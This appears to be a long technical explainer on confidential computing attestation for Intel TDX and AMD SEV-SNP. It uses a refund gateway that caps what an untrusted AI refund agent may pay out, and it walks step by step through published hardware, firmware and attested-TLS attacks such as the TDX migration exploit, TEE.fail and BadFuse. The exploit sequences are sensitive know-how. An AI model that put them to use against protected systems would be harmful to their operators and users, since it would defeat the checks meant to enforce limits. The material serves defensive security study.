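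The registers make it easier to record a changing refund policy on TDX because the retailer doesn't need to add a virtual TPM. But like a virtual TPM, they miss whatever a compromised kernel doesn't report.

On TDX, the processor only authenticates the local report, and software in the quoting enclave signs the quote that outsiders check. Descriptions are often loose about this, and Yang and colleagues write that the processor signs the quote. Because the quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, the payment service relies on SGX as well as TDX. On SEV-SNP, the secure processor both measures the VM and signs the report, so there is no second TEE to trust and the provider doesn't need to run a quote generation service.

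Because Intel and AMD firmware is judged differently, different people have to act when someone finds a flaw. Intel can change a server's status from UpToDate to OutOfDate by publishing a new list, and a verifier that fetches the list needs no other change. With AMD, somebody at the payment service has to read the security bulletin and raise the minimum, but the service decides for itself when to stop accepting old firmware.

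### Security reviews of the TDX module

A flaw in the TDX module can invalidate evidence even if every signature is correct, because the module produces the measurements. Google (2023) reviewed version 1.0 and found ten security issues, which Intel mitigated before it released the production processors. Version 1.5 then added 34,862 lines of code for new features, including live migration, which lets a provider move a running domain to another server.

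For live migration, each of the two servers runs a small migration domain. These domains authenticate each other and exchange encryption keys. The TDX module on the first server encrypts and exports the memory and settings of the domain being moved, and the module on the second server imports them.

The exported settings include the domain's measurements. Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, found that an attacker could forge these measurements. A malicious hypervisor would start its own program with its own migration domain to obtain the keys. It could then export the program, replace the measurements with those of the approved gateway, and import the result, even on the same server. From then on, the attacker's program would get genuine quotes with the gateway's measurements, and the payment service would release the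 credential to it.

A quote also shows whether a domain allows migration, but checking that attribute would not have helped, because the attacker could change it along with the measurements. The flaw was one of six vulnerabilities in the review, and Intel fixed it in module version 1.5.05.

The Google review by Swidowski and colleagues examined version 1.5 in 2025 and found five more. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Intel's account of the same work, counts another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements. Four of the five vulnerabilities could leak the module's own memory. The fifth, with a severity score of 7.9 out of 10, let a hypervisor take over a domain during migration:

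1. The hypervisor starts to import the domain and sends a flood of interrupts. The module pauses after it has written the domain's attributes, with debugging off.
2. The hypervisor calls the command that sets up a new domain. It asks for debugging and includes a deliberately invalid value in a later field.
3. The module writes the new attributes, then reaches the invalid value and returns an error. It doesn't restore the old attributes.
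4. The hypervisor resumes the import. The module does not check the attributes again, so the domain is now open to debugging, and the hypervisor can read the key that decrypts the migrated data.

Swidowski and colleagues built a working exploit and ran it with a single server as both source and destination. The original domain can keep running while the hypervisor exports and decrypts its memory. In the refund example, the gateway could pass attestation and receive the payment credential at 9:00, and the provider could read it at 9:30. Another quote from the original gateway would still show debugging off.

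The attack works only on domains that allow migration. Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is off, at least until providers have installed the fix. The verifier also has to check the module's version, because the 2024 forgery showed that the migration attribute is reliable only on a module recent enough to protect it.

Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities in module versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14, depending on the platform, and supplied the fixes between September and December 2025. Google found no sign that anyone had used the flaws against its customers. Intel planned to update its TCB information only after the public disclosure on 10 February 2026. Until that update, a verifier that relied on the TCB status alone probably could not distinguish a patched server from an unpatched one.

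The review did not cover the quoting enclave, the source code of MCHECK, or attacks that infer secrets from a domain's pattern of memory access. Its results therefore support trust in the parts of the module that the engineers read, but not in the quoting enclave, which signs the quotes.

### Quotes without SGX

Intel is preparing to let the TDX module generate quotes itself. It lists a draft specification, dated February 2026, for community review. The extension is based on DICE, an industry standard for building evidence in layers. In June 2026, *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension* (Xu, 2026) proposed changes to the Linux kernel to support it.

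With the extension, the provider would no longer need a quoting enclave or a separate quote generation service. It also wouldn't need to obtain a certificate from Intel first, because the quote would contain all the attestation evidence. Verifiers would have to support both the old and new formats while providers moved their servers over.

With this change, turning on the three extensions planned so far would use tens of megabytes of memory that the host can never reclaim. The kernel would also set aside a fixed amount of memory for quotes when the server starts. If a later update of the module produced larger quotes, attestation could fail, and the refund gateway would have to stop until the provider fixed the problem.

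With the extension, the payment service would no longer have to trust SGX, but signing would move into the TDX module. At present, a flaw that leaks the module's memory does not expose the attestation key, because the key is in a separate enclave. After the change, the key's safety would depend on how well the extension is isolated from the rest of the module, and the 2025 review found four ways to leak that module's memory.

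## Verifying the evidence and releasing credentials

The gateway sends the verifier its evidence, either an AMD report or an Intel quote. The verifier decides whether that evidence is sufficient for the payment service to release the credential used to move money. A verifier with inadequate checks can accept false evidence even if the hardware works perfectly.

### The procedure, step by step

Asad and colleagues set out the checks for SEV-SNP. The same order works for TDX with Intel's certificates and collateral.

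1. Parse the evidence. The verifier reads the fields that tell it which certificates it needs, such as the processor family, the chip identity and the reported TCB. The sender may be hostile, so the parser must cope with malformed files. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, point to a 2012 flaw in how the OpenSSL library parsed certificates, which could let an attacker run code on the machine that read one. An attacker who did this to a verifier could approve any program.
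2. Obtain the certificates. The verifier can fetch them from the manufacturer or accept them from the sender, since it is about to check them anyway. If the verifier fetches the certificate for the wrong firmware version, the signature check will fail and it will reject a sound gateway.
3. Check the chain against a pinned root, which is a copy of the manufacturer's root key that the verifier stores permanently. If the verifier downloaded the root each time, someone on the network could substitute a false root with matching certificates and a false report, and every signature would verify. The verifier also compares the TCB version in the certificate with the one in the report. Otherwise a thief with the signing key for an old version could claim a newer one.
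4. Check revocation. Without this step, a stolen key would keep working after the manufacturer had withdrawn it. A verifier that carries on when it has no recent list is nearly as exposed, because an attacker on the network can block the download.
5. Check the signature. Otherwise the host could take a genuine report and change the measurement or the debug bit. On TDX the verifier also has to check the quoting enclave's key and identity, as described earlier.
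6. Appraise the contents. Without this step, the verifier would accept any program on genuine hardware, including a gateway with a limit of 20,000 dollars.

### An appraisal policy for the refund gateway

The payment service can write its requirements for both platforms as six conditions:

| Condition | On SEV-SNP | On TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Approved image | The launch digest is one of the auditor's reference values | MRTD and RTMR[0] to RTMR[2] match the reference values, and the log for RTMR[3] contains only approved entries |
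| No debugging | The debug bit is 0 | All debug flags are 0 |
| Recent firmware | Each component of the reported TCB meets its minimum | The status is UpToDate, or an exception that the service approved in advance |
| No migration | The launch settings forbid it | The attributes forbid it, and the TDX module is recent enough for them to be reliable |
| Right recipient | The report data equals the hash that the verifier calculates | The same |
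| Right privilege level | The level is the one at which the gateway's kernel runs | The quote has no such field |

The gateway fails verification if it misses any condition. The verifier has to compare the firmware component versions one by one. AMD packs them into a single number, and a verifier that compared the packed numbers could accept an old version of one component because another component's version was high.

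A stricter policy could also require the protections described earlier, such as ciphertext hiding or the check for memory aliases. Each added requirement reduces the number of servers the retailer can rent.

### Tying the evidence to one gateway

Suppose the retailer runs the approved gateway on server A and an altered one with a $20,000 limit on server B. The payment service connects to B and asks for evidence. B requests a report from A and passes it on. The report's signature, measurement and firmware version are all genuine, but the report describes A, and the payment service is connected to B.

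To prevent this, the payment service first sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The approved gateway generates a key pair inside the TEE and fills the report data with:

SHA-512(nonce || public key || policy hash)

SHA-512 produces 64 bytes, exactly the size of the field. The payment service chose the nonce, and the gateway sends the public key and the policy along with its evidence, so the verifier can recompute the hash. The payment service then encrypts the credential to that public key. The next table shows why the hash must include both the nonce and the key.

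| What the report data covers | What server B can do | Does B get the credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Send any old report from A with a public key of its own | Yes |
| The nonce | Forward the nonce to A and send the new report with a public key of its own | Yes |
| A's public key | Send an old report from A | Only if it has a private key that A once used |
| The nonce and A's public key | Forward the nonce to A and send the new report | Only if it has the private key that A is using now |

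The nonce limits the damage from an old leak. Suppose A's private key leaked in March and the retailer restarted A with a new key in April. Without a nonce, the thief could still use a report from March to collect a credential in June.

Asad and colleagues note that this binding fails if an attacker takes over the gateway before it requests its evidence, because the attacker can then put the hash of their own key in the report data.

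### Attested TLS and the wrong gateway

Most connections on the internet use TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and normally checks the server's name. Attested TLS combines the handshake, which sets up the connection, with a check of the server's evidence. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends RA-TLS, in which the server places its evidence in an extra field of its certificate. The client can then check the certificate and the evidence during the handshake. In the refund example, the payment service is the client and the gateway is the server.

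An outside authority signs an ordinary TLS certificate after checking the server's name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, that send evidence in place of such a certificate. The client then learns which program the server runs but not whose server it is. Usama and Peg (2026) explain that an attacker can divert the client to a different data center if the server's name is unchecked and the measurement contains no hostname.

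If two retailers run the same approved gateway, an attacker on the network could divert the payment service's connection from the first retailer to the second, whose evidence would pass every check. The second retailer's gateway would then receive the first retailer's credential, and its agent could issue refunds of up to 200 dollars from the first retailer's account.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) argues that diversion is harmless unless it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically open, because identical programs in genuine TEEs deserve equal trust. That is reasonable if the client only wants an approved program to process its data, but not if the client is releasing a credential that belongs to one retailer's account, so the payment service should also require an ordinary certificate in the retailer's name.

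### Relaying a session

A second attack works even if the client checks the server's name, but the attacker must first steal or guess the private key that the gateway uses to sign its TLS handshakes.

In a TLS handshake, the two sides agree on a secret that an eavesdropper cannot calculate. In a toy version with small numbers, each side picks a private number, raises 5 to that power, and sends the other side the remainder after division by 23. Each side then raises the number it receives to its own private power and again keeps the remainder after division by 23. Both sides get the same result, which is the session secret.

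1. The payment service picks 6 and sends 8. The attacker intercepts the connection, picks 7 and sends 17. Both calculate the session secret 12.
2. The attacker signs this handshake with the stolen key, so it appears to come from the gateway.
3. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real gateway. The attacker picks 5 and sends 20, the gateway picks 3 and sends 10, and their session secret is 19.
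4. The attacker forwards the payment service's nonce to the gateway. The gateway returns new evidence with this nonce and the hash of its public key.
5. The attacker passes the evidence on. The nonce is correct, and the key matches the signature on the handshake. The payment service sends its data under the secret 12, which the attacker knows.

If the evidence had also covered the session secret, the payment service would have found 19 where it expected 12.

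*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which evidence can be tied to a connection: the session secret, the keys that encrypt the handshake, and the keys that encrypt the data afterwards. The analysis used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the analysis proved that seven ways of tying evidence to a connection during the handshake are insecure. These used nonces, the server's public key, an early value from the handshake, or combinations of these. The model covered only connections in which the server alone proves its identity.

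The people who found the flaw wrote the second document as an IETF draft, which the IETF has not adopted as a standard. They say a peer-reviewed conference has accepted the underlying analysis. The vendors' responses also support the finding. Cocos AI, which makes a confidential computing system for AI, acknowledged the flaw, and CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected on both SEV-SNP and TDX. In *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, Oina and Miladinovic announced a new design for Cocos AI that binds evidence at the second level. The draft lists two further advisories that Cocos AI published in August 2026, each with a severity of 9.1 out of 10. In September 2026, another company, Privasys, moved attestation from during the handshake to just after it.

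*Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed moving attestation after the handshake as a fix for diversion. By then both sides share the session's secrets, so the evidence can include a value derived from them. The client must not send anything confidential until it has checked the evidence.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea without changing the application or its TLS software. In its system, TLSLatch, the confidential VM attests that the public number in the server's handshake came from inside the VM. A filter on the client's machine holds back outgoing data until this check succeeds. In the toy example, the real gateway could attest only its own number, 10, but the payment service had received 17, so the check would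 fail. The draft by Sardar and colleagues requires the evidence to include a secret known to both ends, so the two groups disagree about how much binding is enough.

In their own tests on Hygon servers, Gu and colleagues found that TLSLatch completed 1 KB requests in 56.9% to 65.5% less time than a design that wraps one TLS connection in another. They also note that an attacker doesn't need a copied key if it has both the service's identity credential and access to a live TEE that the client's policy accepts. A policy that accepted any genuine AMD server would therefore make session binding almost useless, but the refund policy accepts only the approved gateway.

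The relay is more serious if the private key can leak easily. Sakurai argues that, where the evidence covers the server's key, an attacker would need physical access to get that key. But this conclusion assumes away bugs in the protected program, which could easily leak a key. The draft adds that keys could be predictable, citing a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could return poor random numbers while reporting success. It doesn't claim that anyone has broken an attested connection this way.

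### Releasing the payment credential

For the refund gateway, fixing TLS is not enough. If the payment service encrypts the credential to a long-lived key and that key leaks, the thief can decrypt the credential however well the connection is protected. The gateway should therefore make a new key pair for each credential, in addition to the key it uses for TLS:

1. The payment service sends a nonce.
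2. The gateway generates a one-use key pair and requests evidence that covers the nonce, the new public key and the current policy.
3. The verifier runs the whole procedure and checks every condition in the policy.
4. If the evidence passes, the payment service creates a payment credential for one epoch, encrypts it to the one-use public key and sends it.
5. The gateway decrypts the credential and erases the one-use private key.

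An attacker who has stolen only the gateway's TLS key cannot complete this exchange, because the approved gateway requests evidence only for keys it generated itself. The attacker therefore cannot get evidence for a key the attacker generated. The exchange gives the same protection as session binding because the evidence covers a secret that exists only for this delivery.

The payment service has to verify the evidence before it releases the credential. If it sent the credential first and checked the evidence a minute later, an altered gateway could issue 600 refunds in that minute at the agent's usual rate. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends the same order, under the name "attest-then-provision", to avoid the flaw in attested TLS. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product built this way.

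When credentials depend on attestation, customers don't have to ask for evidence themselves, which proof-of-guardrail requires them to do. If the retailer starts an altered gateway, the gateway can approve a refund of 20,000 dollars, but the payment service will reject the request because the gateway has no valid credential. The retailer also has a reason to keep its evidence valid, since its refunds stop when the evidence fails verification.

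Customers still have to trust the payment service to appraise the evidence. If it released credentials without doing so, refunds would go through as usual and no customer could tell.

### Who runs the verifier

The payment service can delegate the procedure to a separate verifier and act on its signed result. That result must include the gateway's public key and the nonce. If it contained only "approved", the altered gateway on server B could present a result that the verifier had issued for server A.

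| Who runs the verifier | What the payment service must also trust | Main drawback for the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| The payment service | Nothing outside its own organization | Its staff must maintain the software, the certificate lists and the minimum versions |
| The cloud provider | The provider's service and its signing key | The provider could start an altered gateway and approve it |
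| The chip manufacturer | The manufacturer's online service, in addition to its hardware | The manufacturer judges the seriousness of its own flaws |
| An independent body | A new organization, its staff and its signing key | A break-in there could affect every payment service that uses it |

A provider that runs the verifier regains much of the power it lost by using the TEE. The check would still catch a retailer that secretly raised its limit, as long as the provider did not collude with the retailer, so a payment service that worries only about its merchants might accept this arrangement. Having the manufacturer run the verifier adds less risk, since the payment service already depends on the manufacturer's keys and firmware. The manufacturer would still need the auditor's reference values.

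The auditor already supplies the reference values. If it also ran the verifier, an intruder in its systems could approve both a bad image and the evidence for it. The payment service could instead require matching results from two organizations, but refunds would then stop whenever either was offline.

Speed matters little in choosing between local and cloud verification. Judging by Sakurai's figures, checking a TDX quote locally took about 14 ms, while checking an SGX quote through Microsoft's cloud service took about 120 ms, including network time. The gateway needs this check only once per credential, so either delay would be acceptable. For a payment service that handles large sums, running its own verifier is the best choice if it can maintain the software.

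### Evidence that comes with its own checking code

A verifier needs more maintenance with each new platform it supports. Trustee, an open-source verifier, includes 11 separate modules for different kinds of evidence. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that these modules run inside the verifier with its full privileges, so a bug in the code for one platform can compromise the results for all the others.

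Their system, TrustMee, removes this code from the verifier. The machine under test sends its evidence with a small program that knows how to check it, or with a reference to one. The manufacturer normally writes and signs the program. The verifier then works as follows:

1. It hashes the checking program and identifies its signer.
2. It runs the program in a sandbox, a restricted environment with a limited amount of computing time. Programs from unknown signers have no network access.
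3. The program checks the signatures and certificates and returns the contents of the evidence as a list of claims.
4. The verifier adds the program's hash and signer to the claims, compares everything with the appraisal policy, and signs the result.

The retailer supplies the program that checks its evidence, and could write one that approves everything. To prevent this, the verifier treats the checking program as another measured item, and the payment service's policy accepts claims only from a program with an approved hash or signer. The verifier must choose that policy before the program runs. If the program's output, such as "this is TDX evidence", determined the policy, a false program could select one that would accept its claims.

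As with signed images, approving a signer leaves old versions valid, so Sadri Sinaki and colleagues give each signature an expiry date to stop an attacker from using a version with a known flaw forever. The sandbox does not protect against an approved program that accepts bad evidence because of an honest mistake. The design also assumes that no program can escape from the sandbox.

Once the verifier had loaded the checking programs, TrustMee verified TDX and SGX evidence as fast as Trustee did. On SEV-SNP evidence it took less than 3 ms longer when the verifier's machine accelerated the cryptography.

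The researchers also wrote a program that reads a container system's policy file and lists what the file permits, whereas Trustee's own policy check receives only the file's hash. A similar program for refunds could check the hardware evidence, confirm the policy's hash, and return the claim "limit 200". The payment service could then accept any limit up to 200 dollars without listing each policy file in advance.

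### Proposed claims for AI agents

A verifier and a payment service from different companies need a common format for such claims. The IETF defined one in 2025, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), and TrustMee produces its results in a related format. EAT has no claims specific to AI. Messous (2026) proposes some in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, an individual draft that expires on 27 August 2026.

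The proposed claims differ in how much support they can get from a TEE:

| Claim | Contents | What a TEE can confirm |
|---|---|---|
| ai-model-hash | A hash of the model's weights and architecture | The hash is correct, if measured software calculates it before loading the model |
| input-policy-digest | A hash of the policy on the model's inputs | The same, for the policy file |
| allowed-apis | The addresses that the agent may call | The list is genuine, but other software has to enforce it |
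| training-data-id | The data set used for training | Nothing, if the training took place elsewhere |
| dp-epsilon | A measure of privacy protection during training | Nothing, for the same reason |

Tokens can contain other tokens, so one token could describe a server, the confidential VM on it, the agent in that VM and the agent's models. Messous wants the layer beneath the agent to report the model's hash, because the agent could report a false one. If one part fails its check, the verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust.

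The payment service wouldn't need most of these claims, because the gateway treats the agent as untrusted whatever model it runs. The claim it needs most is the refund policy in force, which has no exact counterpart in the draft. The nearest claim, input-policy-digest, concerns what goes into a model, not what an agent may do. Under the draft, the agent's operator also signs the agent's part of the token, and in the refund example the operator is the retailer. The security considerations section is still empty, so the draft gives no guidance yet on how a verifier should treat a claim that the operator has a motive to falsify.

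## What has to be trusted, and where that trust has failed

A verifier can make every check correctly and still accept false evidence, because the checks rely on hardware that it cannot inspect. When the payment service releases its credential to the gateway, it makes six assumptions:

| Assumption | What can happen in the refund example if it is false |
|---|---|
| The chip's design and manufacture keep its secrets safe | An attacker extracts a signing key and writes evidence for a gateway that isn't running |
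| The manufacturer's root keys are safe | An attacker certifies processors that don't exist |
| The firmware and microcode enforce the isolation | The cloud provider alters the gateway while it runs |
| The cryptography is sound, and so is the way the chip uses it | Someone who sees only encrypted memory works out the gateway's keys |
| Whoever can touch the server doesn't attack it | That person reads or changes the gateway's memory |
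| The measured software has no exploitable bug | A malformed request takes over the approved gateway |

The attacks below break every assumption except the one about root keys. Researchers extracted keys from individual processors, but not the root keys that AMD and Intel use to certify them.

### What the vendors' threat models cover

AMD and Intel design their TEEs to resist an attacker who controls all the software on the host. The next table is based on Asad and colleagues' account of SEV-SNP and Rezabek and colleagues' account of both companies' TEEs.

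| Threat | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious host software | Yes | The hypervisor tries to overwrite the refund limit |
| Passive physical attacks | Yes | A technician removes a memory module and reads it elsewhere |
| Active physical attacks | No | Someone attaches a device to the memory of a running server |
| Side channels | Not in general | The hypervisor infers a key from the timing of the gateway's work |
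| Loss of availability | No | The provider switches the gateway off |
| Bugs in the VM's own software | No | An attacker exploits a flaw in the gateway's kernel |

The lack of an availability guarantee does little harm here, because the gateway fails closed. Side channels are more dangerous, because an attacker who inferred the payment credential could use it without going through the gateway. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) lists attacks that extracted secrets from AMD's confidential VMs through performance counters and power readings. AMD has closed some of these channels on newer processors, but Asad and colleagues say the risk remains.

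In most clouds, the company that runs the hypervisor also owns the building. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP users don't have to trust that company to run the hypervisor, but they still have to trust it with the physical machine, because active physical attacks are excluded from the threat model.

### When the operator owns the server

So far the retailer has rented its server from a cloud provider. The retailer would gain from a higher refund limit, but its engineers cannot open the machine, and the cloud provider, which can, gains nothing from the retailer's refunds. Rezabek and colleagues rely on this separation, treating the data center as a disinterested third party that would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking a customer's server.

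Suppose the retailer moves the gateway to a server in its own office to save money. The retailer now has the machine that enforces the policy restraining it, a motive to tamper with it, and as much time as it wants. An AI developer that runs its own data center is in the same position when it tells a regulator that every action of its models passes through an approved program. In both cases the most important attacker is the operator, and the vendors' threat model leaves that attacker out.

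Renting a server doesn't solve the problem if the verifier accepts any genuine processor. The retailer can then buy a second-hand server, extract its signing key and use the key to sign evidence for the approved gateway. Ordinary evidence doesn't show whether the server is in the retailer's office or the provider's data center.

Some cryptocurrency systems already work this way, because anyone whose machine passes attestation can join. One is BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection.

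### Attacks on the memory of a running server

Intel's server TEEs and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the gateway writes "yes" or "no" to one address after each decision, and someone watching the connection to the memory sees 7F, 7F, C2, 7F. If the observer knows that the gateway refused the third request, they can infer that it approved the other three without having the encryption key. Similar reasoning can reveal a cryptographic key if the pattern of memory accesses depends on it.

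Other attacks create memory aliases. If a 16 GB memory module reports that it holds 32 GB, the processor will use addresses that don't exist, and the module may treat address 20 GB as address 4 GB. The hardware guards the gateway's data at 4 GB, but an attacker can then reach the same data at 20 GB.

| Attack | Hardware | Access needed | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Change to the data by which a memory module reports its size | Read and write access to protected memory |
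| WireTap (2025) | Intel's 3rd Gen Xeon with DDR4 memory | A device on the memory connection | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Servers with DDR4 memory, including 3rd Gen Xeon | A device on the memory connection | Access to protected memory through aliases created after startup |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | A device on the memory connection and control of the operating system | Intel attestation keys, and keys inside AMD confidential VMs |

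BadRAM usually requires physical access to the memory module, though Shen and Qin note that some attacks of this kind are possible from software. The server maker MiTAC Computing dates AMD's bulletin on BadRAM to December 2024. An attacker who can write to protected memory doesn't have to forge evidence, because they can let the approved gateway produce genuine evidence and then change a value in its memory from 200 to 20,000.

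The TEE.fail attack worked on the newest servers, and Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for it for under 1,000 dollars with second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about 170,000 dollars. They tested 5th Gen Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 processors. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and the Xeon 6 as affected.

On Intel servers with the status UpToDate, meaning they had every available patch, the researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the key that signs quotes. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX evidence, even outside a TEE. A quote forged this way could meet every condition in the appraisal policy, and the payment service would then send the credential to a program with no limit.

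The forged quotes also defeated GPU attestation. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check without breaking its keys, by using evidence from a GPU in another computer while running the work without protection. A verifier relies on the CPU's evidence to establish that the GPU is in the same machine, so anyone who can forge that evidence can claim that any GPU is in their machine. An operator could therefore falsely claim that a particular model had assessed a refund, or that nobody else had seen the customer's letter.

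The result on AMD was narrower because the researchers extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library inside a confidential VM, but not the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor, not from a device attached to the memory. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report's claim that SEV-SNP can no longer be trusted after the attack, which blurs the difference between extracting these keys and extracting the attestation key.

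Even so, the AMD result is serious for the refund gateway, because an attacker who obtained the gateway's decryption key could read the payment credential without forging a report. A one-use key might not help, because on Intel the researchers recovered an attestation key by observing a single signature.

Shared keys make the damage worse. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain system with a market value of 57 million dollars, whose validators all hold the same master key inside SGX. Extracting a single node's key gave them the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. The payment service can avoid this by giving each gateway its own credential.

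### Failures in firmware and microcode

A hypervisor can exploit flaws in firmware and microcode without physical access to the server, so these attacks fall within the vendors' threat models. On Intel, the TDX module flaws described earlier let a hypervisor forge a domain's measurements or open the domain to debugging.

On AMD processors, StackWarp lets a malicious hypervisor corrupt the stack pointer of a confidential VM. The stack holds a program's temporary values and the address to which each function should return. Changing the pointer might let an attacker make the gateway skip its comparison with 200. The evidence would still be genuine and contain the correct measurement, because the attack changes the program's behavior after it has been measured.

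AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* traces the flaw to an undocumented control bit that the hypervisor should not have been able to set. The bulletin lists EPYC processors from Milan to Turin (Zen 3 to Zen 5) as affected and says the older Naples and Rome are not. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement from the German research center where most of the discoverers work, gives a wider range, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The two may differ in scope, since SEV-SNP began with Milan.

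AMD rated the flaw 3.2 out of 10 (low) on one version of the standard scale and 4.6 (medium) on another. It assessed the flaw as causing no loss of confidentiality and only a limited loss of integrity. The researchers, however, told SecurityWeek that attackers could steal keys and passwords and gain lasting control of a system. AMD's rating seems too low for an enforcement program, where one skipped comparison can defeat the policy.

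AMD released fixed microcode in July 2025, six months before the attack was disclosed on 15 January 2026. A verifier can require the fixed version, but AMD did not add the minimum values to its bulletin until 27 February, six weeks after the disclosure. The values also differ within one generation, with a minimum of 0xDE for ordinary Milan chips and 0x47 for the Milan-X variant. A verifier that applied the Milan-X minimum to both could accept an ordinary Milan server without the fix.

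An earlier flaw, EntrySign, let an attacker with administrator rights load malicious microcode, because AMD's processors did not properly verify the signature on microcode updates. Even a sound signature algorithm gives no protection if the chip checks signatures badly. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025), Google reported the flaw in September 2024, AMD fixed it that December, and the disclosure followed in February 2025. AMD says a confidential VM can confirm the fix through its attestation report.

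Another failure, RMPocalypse, involved the table that records which VM owns each page of memory. The secure processor and the main cores were not properly synchronized during setup, and a malicious hypervisor could control the table's initial contents. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists Milan, Genoa and Turin servers as affected and dates AMD's bulletin to October 2025. AMD again released firmware to fix the flaw.

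### The root seed on AMD Milan

Patches help a verifier only if old, vulnerable firmware cannot sign evidence as new firmware. AMD ensures this with a chain of hashes. Each processor hashes its secret root seed 246 times to get the secret for version 9 of a firmware component, and 247 times to get the secret for version 8. An attacker who steals the version 8 secret can hash it once more to get the version 7 secret, but would have to reverse the hash to get the version 9 secret.

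Someone with the root seed can calculate the secret for every firmware version. Shen and Qin extracted this seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, and could then forge valid attestation reports for any version. A payment service that raised its minimum firmware version would still accept the forgeries.

The attack needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which an administrator can do remotely. MilanLaunchy first uses old firmware to run unauthorized code on the secure processor. BadFuse then targets the fuses that hold the seed. AMD had blocked software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them, and Shen and Qin found that write access was enough to recover the seed.

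AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes MilanLaunchy as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that doesn't work on newer firmware. AMD told the researchers that BadFuse required no action because it depends on MilanLaunchy, and therefore on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

This reply does not resolve the problem for a verifier. A malicious host can reinstall the old firmware because the chip's permanent startup code cannot block it. The hash chain was supposed to make such a rollback harmless by keeping newer keys inaccessible, but BadFuse removes that protection.

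The payment service can protect itself by rejecting every certificate issued under AMD's key for the Milan family. It would lose access to sound Milan servers, but it cannot tell a forged report from a real one. Reports signed with a provider's VLEK may not be a safe alternative, because AMD uses the chip's own key to protect the VLEK during delivery. A stolen seed could therefore expose a key that many servers share, although Shen and Qin do not demonstrate this.

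For future chips, Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the fuses and removing the option to replace AMD's public key. AMD could also derive each signing key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, so that altered firmware would get a different key. But newer firmware could then no longer produce older versions' keys, which providers use while they wait for new certificates.

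Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the endorsement keys of three AMD EPYC chips that predated SEV-SNP. Those keys didn't depend on the firmware version, so no update could replace them. A 2021 attack that disturbed the processor's voltage reached the versioned secrets on chips up to Zen 3, but it required opening the server, whereas Shen and Qin later achieved the same result from software.

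### Failures in the measured software

A host can run its own code in a VM even when the launch measurement matches the reference value. Shen and Qin describe work by Takekoshi and colleagues on ACPI tables, which list a machine's hardware for the operating system. The host supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs. The launch measurement doesn't cover the tables, so a malicious host could use them to inject code into the kernel of an approved VM. In the refund example, the auditor has to check how the gateway's kernel handles such programs, because they can't be detected by comparing the measurement with the reference value.

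Two other attacks, Heckler and WeSee, exploit how the kernel responds to interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. The hypervisor normally delivers interrupts, so a malicious hypervisor can send one that makes the kernel behave unsafely. Asad and colleagues describe a newer AMD feature that lets the VM list the interrupts it will accept and has the hardware block all others.

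Shen and Qin suggest using SEV-SNP's privilege levels to limit the harm from attacks on the kernel. For the refund gateway, this means putting the 200-dollar check and the payment credential inside the service module.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail on 28 October 2025. Intel said the research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and pointed to the threat model in its own technical paper. Both companies had taken the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

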